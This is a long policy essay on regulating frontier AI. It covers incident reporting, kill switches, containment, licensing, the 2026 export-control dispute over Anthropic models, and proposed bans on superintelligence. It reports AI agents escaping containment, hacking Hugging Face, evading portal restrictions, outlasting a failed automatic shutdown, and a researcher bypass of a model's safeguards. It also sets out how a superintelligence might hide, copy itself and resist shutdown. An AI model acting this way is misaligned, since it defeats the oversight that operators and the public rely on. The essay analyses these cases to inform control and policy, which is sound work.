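OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests. It later found that the system prompt and software around its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is somewhat weaker evidence because OpenAI had improved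 the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

Testers have good reason to switch off a model's refusals when they measure its hacking ability, but no comparable reason to switch off monitoring. A rule for dangerous tests should treat the two separately.

### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports let other companies and governments respond to a failure that the developer didn't prevent. The American laws and bills give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to report. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a day after it connected the two events, so it would have met even the shortest deadline if the clock started when it made that connection. An earlier report could have helped, but nobody made one in late May, when agents had reached the internet but had not yet harmed anyone.

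A good rule would therefore cover near misses. For example, a developer might have 72 hours to tell a regulator, in confidence, that a model had reached a network it was supposed to be cut off from. Most such reports would be unremarkable, but if an agency had received one from OpenAI in May, it might have connected that report to Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure sooner than OpenAI did.

Other incidents took far longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. After another late disclosure, TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* quoted the company's explanation that neither it nor the wider field had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment".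 A regulator could set one fairly easily. Under OpenAI's present policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements, so the company still decides what the public hears.

Helen Toner, who heads the policy centre CSET, argued that OpenAI should share far more detail about the break-in so that others could learn from it (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI later published a technical report and gave METR and Redwood data for their own investigation, but it did not give the logs to two members of Congress who had asked for them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). The risk that some of those records could help attackers is a reason to keep them from the public, but a poor reason to let the company choose its investigators. A law could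 require developers to preserve the logs and hand them to an official investigator, as airlines do after a crash.

### Stopping a model

OpenAI's first response in July was to stop frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume separately once that work was secure, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week training pause in August was an additional measure. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff must pause the activity behind any of its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

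The arrangement failed on 20 September. An agent in a supposedly offline training environment found a gap in the network's filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one.

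OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system OpenAI has since built to stop models across its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works at the server level, so researchers' programs don't need their own stop functions. It also halts output if Control Room itself breaks down. This feature is worth including in a rule, because a shutdown system that fails silently is worse than one that sometimes stops work unnecessarily.

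But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. In September, 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. In the earlier incident, almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the response that stopped the tests. Faster detection and clearer authority would have saved much more time than a faster switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models. It would be more useful if it also required unannounced drills in which an inspector times the response from the first suspicious action to the shutdown of the last running copy.

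Shutdown also can't undo what a model has already done, so OpenAI now puts more effort into containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. It is much better to discover this in a deliberate test than by accident. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new rules but considers training security the least controversial area to regulate, and much of it basic hygiene.

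### Checks before internal use

Containment ends when staff start to use a model for ordinary work. At OpenAI, a model at that stage can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before this stage, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it. Afterwards, the company monitors everything the model does. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI sets them and decides whether it has met them.

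A regulator could step in earlier, before training. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a federal agency that would monitor frontier systems at every stage. A model can't be tested until it exists, so a check before training would mostly cover whether the developer's containment holds, who watches the training run, and what result would make the developer stop.

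The next opportunity is just before internal use. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model, a short code computed from its exact weights, so that the developer couldn't later substitute a different version. During the wait, staff could keep training that version but otherwise use it only for safety testing. Training would be allowed because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for one purpose.

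The proposal is unusually specific, and an auditor could enforce it without judging how dangerous a model is. Its main gap is that the waiting period permits testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened, so the proposal would also need containment rules. The other difficulty is the length of the wait. Ten days is easy to bear, but 90 days is three-quarters of the four-month gap between the best closed and open-weight models. Developers under the rule would be doing research with older tools, a limit their foreign rivals would not face.

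Stricter proposals limit which models companies may use for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would allow only models the company has released. He calculates that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index for much of 2026, and argues that the public should at least be able to see what is driving progress.

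Brinton's rule would make secret leads much smaller, but it gives companies a reason to release dangerous models sooner, since they couldn't otherwise use them for research. It also leaves open whether release to 50 vetted customers counts. Lorica doubts that months of public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools, and he is probably right, because customers don't have those tools. He thinks it would be more practical to require an evaluation, graded by someone outside the company, before a model helps develop its successor. That evaluation could use a copy of the research environment and test whether the model tampers with training data, monitoring or its successor's safety tests.

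### Defining recursive self-improvement

Some proposals would go further and slow or stop development once AI systems begin to improve themselves. In June, Anthropic urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models start building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Rep. Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Both ideas require someone to recognise when self-improvement has begun.

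The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still, so the gains compound. Suppose building a new model takes 12 months. A tool that cuts the time by 10% reduces it once, to 10.8 months. If instead every new model cuts the time needed to build the next one by 10%, then after ten rounds the time is $12 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 4.2$ months and still falling.

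Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, define recursive self-improvement as an AI system that proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Lorica instead distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. He then asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and the two definitions, read literally, lead to opposite answers.

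| Case | All four steps without people | Improves the process of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant fixes a bug in a chatbot's menu | No | No |
| An engineer asks an assistant to speed up the training pipeline, then checks and installs the change | No | Yes |
| An agent designs and runs 1,000 training experiments and picks the best; an engineer approves the result | No | Yes |
| Agents do all of this and start the next training run themselves | Yes | Yes |

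A ban based on the first definition would be easy to avoid, because one employee who clicked "approve" would count as human involvement. The second definition would extend the ban to ordinary work at every AI company. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and AI leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, according to figures Ginns and colleagues cite.

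Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in the term refers to. Anyone drafting a statute would have to specify whether the thing improving is the assistant that edits the pipeline, the model that comes out of it, or the company that runs both.

The term is therefore too loose to trigger a ban, but a rule can be written without it. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines which configurations of AI development call for stronger safeguards, and an inspector can check configurations. A rule could list actions that need a named person's approval, such as starting a large training run, changing a successor's training data, or editing the programs that monitor and test the successor. The coding assistant could still speed up the pipeline, but it would leave a record and couldn't change the safety tests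 without approval.

Such a list protects against a model that sabotages its successor, but it does less to limit the speed of research. Engineers who receive thousands of changes a day will approve many they haven't understood, so the pace of progress could double even if every change had the required approval. A regulator worried about that would have to measure the pace directly. METR did this at Anthropic, but it needed eleven weeks of close access and its estimate had a wide margin of error.

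## Powers to approve, delay or withdraw a model

Conditions on a model bind a company only if someone can hold the model back when the company ignores them. Governments can have this power in four forms, which differ mainly in who has the burden of proof and what happens if officials do nothing.

A duty of notice, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, requires the developer to tell the government about a model before releasing it. A waiting period adds a delay in which the government may object. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days, and regulators who want to block it have to persuade a court. Under a licence, the developer may not release the model until an official approves it. A suspension order applies to a model that people are already using.

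| Power | Who bears the burden of proof | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before release | The government, if it later wants to act | The developer releases the model when it likes |
| Waiting period | The government, if it objects | The developer releases the model when the time runs out |
| Licence | The developer | The model stays unreleased |
| Order after the fact | The government | The model stays in use |

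A new and understaffed agency will often do nothing, so it matters a great deal what the law allows when the agency does not act. Until 2016, a company in the United States could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency objected. This let poorly tested chemicals onto the market. Congress then required the agency to reach a safety finding on every new chemical. Reviews have often run far past 90 days, which keeps some harmless chemicals off the market for months.

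### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

In 2026 the US government moved from a voluntary scheme to something close to a licence in about five weeks, without a new law. It began with a draft executive order that leaked in May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the plan was about as mild as federal intervention could be, though they accepted that a 90-day wait was a real drawback and doubted that the government had enough testers. They cite a policy analyst who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time if reviews took 90 days, and about two if they took 30.

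The White House invited company leaders to the signing of an AI executive order on 21 May, but called it off about three hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and his adviser David Sacks since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement and give China the lead. But days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

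On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. This review takes place before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so the wait before a public release could be longer than 30 days. According to the White House text, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026), the White House added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". On paper, the order is weaker than a duty to notify the government, because a developer may decline to tell it anything.

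### The export-control letter to Anthropic

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

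Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the department had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

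Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later had other models attempt the tasks in the Amazon report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

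That is good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. The tests give little reason to think that nobody will find a more harmful technique, and Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, even a formal licence would not have prevented the dispute, because the government learned of the bypass only after approving the model. A country that licenses models would still need the power to suspend them.

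The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. People who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive a copy of it, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote access to cloud software as something other than an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

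One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Such cases are hard to win because Congress has exempted decisions under the export-control law from the statute that people normally use to challenge an agency. The customer has to argue that the department exceeded its authority, and showing that the decision was unreasonable might not be enough.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the stated danger. A criminal in the United States could have used the same bypass, while the letter cut off security teams in allied countries that wanted the models for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

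It did so in two stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost 19 days offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

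Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In negotiations that began while its best products were switched off, the company promised the government early access to its future models and their safeguards, along with staff time and computing power. These promises go well beyond fixing one bypass and cover much of what the June order had left voluntary.

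### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI told customers in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

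The wide release came 13 days later, on 9 July, after what OpenAI called a green light from the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained in June that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". By July he was describing a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The government has not published any criteria that OpenAI's changes had to meet.

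No law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it had just seen the government take a rival's products offline. Kessler connected the two in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the June order. OpenAI waited for officials to approve the wider release, so for GPT-5.6 the voluntary process had the same default as a licensing system.

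In early August the administration finished the framework that the order had called for and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The review would involve various officials rather than a single office, so it may be hard to establish afterwards who made a decision.

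Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the White House didn't plan to publish the document, and that it was still unpublished in mid-October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the companies that saw it could comment on a draft but could not photograph or scan the final version. The framework also had no process for public incident reports, although the Hugging Face break-in had become public two weeks earlier.

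The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This is backwards as safety policy, because if only one kind of release could be reviewed beforehand, it should be the kind the government can't reverse.

In late September, the White House added a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" to the framework. The commitment, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. The headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that it is not legally binding.

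### Criticism from left and right

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the president having this power without published rules. In its example, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

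*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion and called the June order an involuntary licensing regime. Its main complaint is that nobody knows what a licence requires, and that even the administration "does not seem to know" what would make it comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, criticised policy made through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

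Smaller companies also object to the framework's secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published. Even if the test tasks stay classified, the White House could publish the definitions, the deadlines and the name of the official who decides.

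In the administration's defence, it was dealing with hacking abilities for which Congress had written no rules, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. Bargaining also got a new filter built in less time than most agencies would have needed to schedule a hearing. But outsiders cannot check whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Lutnick may have acted purely because of the bypass, but he cannot prove it without published criteria.

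### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would write down who can stop a model and on what grounds. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
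2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

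A model could therefore be off the market for $45 + 90 = 135$ days before the Secretary had to make a second finding. Anyone who violates an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison.

Under these rules, Lutnick's June letter would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction, and he would have had to send Congress a copy within three days. He would also have had to determine that there was a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a bypass that exposed minor flaws would not have qualified. The bill's power is also better targeted, because an order can apply to particular users or uses and can cover models that a company never releases.

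The bill's protections for developers are weaker than they look. Except for certain constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, and there may never be a final one if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse. Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days, so under the bill a similar dispute could begin and end without a judge reviewing it. The hearing is no substitute for court review, because the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. The government also only has to publish final orders, so customers might learn little about why a model became unavailable. Congress could fix most of these problems by letting a court review a provisional order quickly, for example within seven days.

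Two clauses need closer drafting. The first requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only using methods that the Secretary "has published", so a Secretary who publishes none escapes the duty. The second makes the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter gave a different reason, that foreign military intelligence might use the models. A future Secretary could give that reason again and argue that export controls remain available. If Congress wants to prevent a repeat of June, the clause has to cover any government restriction on a frontier model, whatever the stated reason.

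The bill also depends on an office able to judge these risks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes how much the new Under Secretary would have to do, much of it within 180 days of the bill's passage, including licensing verifiers and setting up confidential channels for incident reports. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

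### Court orders and kill switches

The stalled Senate draft would have required the government to ask a federal court to block a release. The government would then bear the burden of proof from the start, before a judge who doesn't work for the Secretary. This can be quick, since a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day. The weakness is that a judge without technical expertise would have to decide overnight whether a hacking test was realistic, while experts for the company and the government contradicted each other. The FRONTIER Act rightly lets an official act first in a true emergency, but a judge should review the decision much sooner than the bill allows.

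The two House proposals of 19 November leave these choices partly open. The SAFE AI Act outline includes a "targeted" emergency power, but whether it protects developers will depend on the evidence required, the time limits and the role of the courts.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with the separate problem of whether a company is technically able to obey a suspension order. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, an order from Washington would not have stopped the run any faster than OpenAI's own staff did. A legal power to suspend models therefore needs to come with a duty on developers to build and test the means of doing so. That duty is useful even without the power, because a developer will usually want to stop before the government orders it to.

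Proposals for a British kill switch also face the problem that the leading models mostly belong to American companies and run largely on computers abroad. Britain could cut off its own users or shut down domestic data centres, but a model running in Virginia would keep running. The United States has far more power over Britain's access to AI. After the June letter, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut them off a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to have its own AI. A British power would be worth having for misuse of servers in Britain, but for everything else the country would depend on an agreement with Washington about when and how to stop American models.

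### The case for a licence

None of these bills would require a developer to get permission before an ordinary release. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the early case for going further. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread quickly once they exist. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance, with licences among the stronger options.

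The events of 2026 support their premises. OpenAI's researchers didn't intend to build agents that would attack Hugging Face, filters keep failing against determined users, and capable open-weight models follow the leaders within months. An order after the fact works when someone notices the danger in time and can still undo it. It does not help against a pathogen that a model has already helped someone release, or against weights that anyone can download.

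The other argument for a licence is that it would hold all competing developers to the same standard. OpenAI could afford to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it is a rich market leader and had another good model on sale. A smaller rival with six months of cash might have released it. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

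### Capture, abuse, delay and China

Opponents of licensing expect the largest companies to capture the agency, because those companies have the experts and the data, and can afford compliance work that start-ups can't. The August framework fits this worry, since a select group of companies could comment on the draft while others couldn't read it. Advocates reply that licensing need only cover a few very large developers, so start-ups would not have to apply. That would protect small companies but make capture more likely, because the agency would deal only with the same few firms and recruit from them. Published criteria and government-paid testers would do more to prevent capture. The problem also exists without licensing, since companies now write most of the safety rules themselves.

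Political abuse is a more serious objection to licensing after June. An administration that dislikes a company could refuse it a licence, or demand favours before granting one. Supporters of licensing reply that the government has already done much of what critics fear without a licensing law, and that a statute with written criteria would restrain it. Written criteria do make a refusal easier to challenge, but an official can still punish a company by never deciding on its application, which leaves the company no decision to take to court. Under a waiting period, the same official would have to object in writing before a deadline. A waiting period is therefore the better choice for anyone worried about abuse, even if the safety standard is the same.

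Delay does harm that is easy to overlook because the people affected don't know what they missed. Mythos 5 was a tool for finding and fixing security flaws, and defenders lost it for two weeks or more. Supporters of licensing answer that deadlines and early access for defenders can limit the harm. Early access is the more reliable of the two, given the chemicals agency's poor record with its deadline.

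Whether delay would let China catch up depends on how the review works. The best closed models have a four-month lead over the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. If every American release were 30 days late, that lead would fall to about three months and stay there, because each release would be delayed by the same amount. The lead would keep shrinking only if reviews also slowed development of the next model. The August framework could have that effect, since it limits access by the developer's own employees during the review. A government worried about China should therefore allow closely monitored research use during the review, although this would give up some protection against accidents inside the company.

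China's own security assessments suggest that prior review doesn't by itself make a country uncompetitive, though they are largely about political content.

### Free speech

The US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to require permission to speak. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and presume it invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a permit system only if the censor bears the burden of proof, any restraint before a court decision is brief, and the court decides promptly.

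No court has settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The closest precedents concern encryption in the 1990s, when the US government required an export licence to publish some source code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals panel found the licence requirement unconstitutional, partly because officials had no firm deadline for a decision and courts could not review a refusal. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas.

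The government can answer that it regulates what a model does. A program that breaks into hospital computers isn't protected speech just because someone wrote it in a programming language, and courts more readily uphold rules aimed at a harmful function than rules aimed at a message. Model weights are also less like an essay than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read.

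On that reasoning, a licence based on hacking tests would have a fair chance in court if it covered access to a model on the developer's servers. Its chances would be poor if officials also judged the model's political opinions, and the Center for American Progress thinks it easy to imagine this administration secretly demanding changes to those opinions. A licence to publish weights is the most vulnerable to legal challenge because publication is close to what the encryption cases protected, but the safety case for a licence is also strongest there. Leaving open models out of the August framework may be attractive partly because it avoids this legal risk.

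The FRONTIER Act could also conflict with *Freedman*. If a model is speech, 45 days is a long time to restrain it without judicial review. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it isn't clear that a developer could challenge a particular order on constitutional grounds. Earlier judicial review would make the bill fairer and more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

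A court might still accept a restraint if the danger were grave enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information. A licence requirement for open weights could fail for the same reason if a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model while the American one is waiting for approval.

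### Reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason to rely less on holding models back. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want institutions to reform, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient hospital, for example, could install security fixes within days and keep working when its computers fail.

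Resilience also protects against foreign and stolen models, which no American licence can do, and it doesn't require officials to predict which models will be dangerous. It works well against most cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. It works less well against a new pathogen, because vaccines and hospital capacity take far longer to build than a model takes to spread, and less well still if AI systems themselves escape control. The argument about the pace of change also applies to the institutions that would have to reform.

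A government needs some power to delay a model, and the default should depend on whether it can reverse a mistake. For a model on the developer's servers, a 30-day waiting period with published criteria is enough if the government can also issue an emergency order, with quick access to a court. If officials miss the deadline, the developer can release the model, and the government can still suspend it later. For the open release of a model that has crossed a high threshold for biological or hacking ability, the developer should need approval, provided the courts allow it. Few models would need approval at any one time, which limits both the queue and the opportunities for abuse.

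The 30-day waiting period is worthwhile only if people use it to fix software flaws, for example by patching systems at thousands of power companies and banks. Otherwise, attackers get the same opportunity a month later. Executive Order 14409 includes a sensible provision for this, which has received much less attention than the review. It tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes.

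## Bans on superintelligence and how the banned thing is defined

Under licensing, a developer can release a model once it has convinced an official that the model is safe. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think no developer could honestly do that today, because nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. The ban they propose is in effect a deployment standard that no system can yet meet.

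The best-known proposal to ban superintelligence is a short statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. A draft Senate bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, which are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

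### The case for a ban

Supporters begin by noting that companies already lose control of weaker systems. In September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped control and hacked other companies. It also listed the three companies' promises to stop or pause if a model outgrew its safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to keep them. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

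People could recover from those incidents because they could still find the agents and shut them down. A superintelligence would presumably be better than its overseers at hiding, copying itself and resisting shutdown, so people might not get a second chance to stop it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

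Testing the finished system would not solve this. A system able to defeat its overseers could behave well until its release, or it could defeat them during testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

Regulators may also have little time to react. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. If that compressed years of progress into months, a regulator could still be reviewing one alarming result when a much stronger system arrived. Olson (2026) reports a similar warning from AI pioneers in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

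The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that companies contain their models badly, but much weaker evidence that nobody could ever contain a superintelligence. Supporters of a ban don't need to prove that containment is impossible. If a failure could be permanent, it is reasonable to make the developer show that it won't happen, provided the ban covers only systems that could cause such a failure. The definition has to identify those systems, which makes it the hardest part of the law to write.

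### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its full text is public as S. 5493.

The definition changed before the bill was introduced. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers call a system that matches people AGI, so this ban on superintelligence would also have covered AGI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

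The bill goes well beyond superintelligence. It bans building, possessing or funding any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system needs only one to be banned. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

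The bill would also pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a federal charter, and the department's approval before each public release. The ban on superintelligence, unlike the pause, is permanent. In that respect the bill is stricter than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift their ban if their conditions were met.

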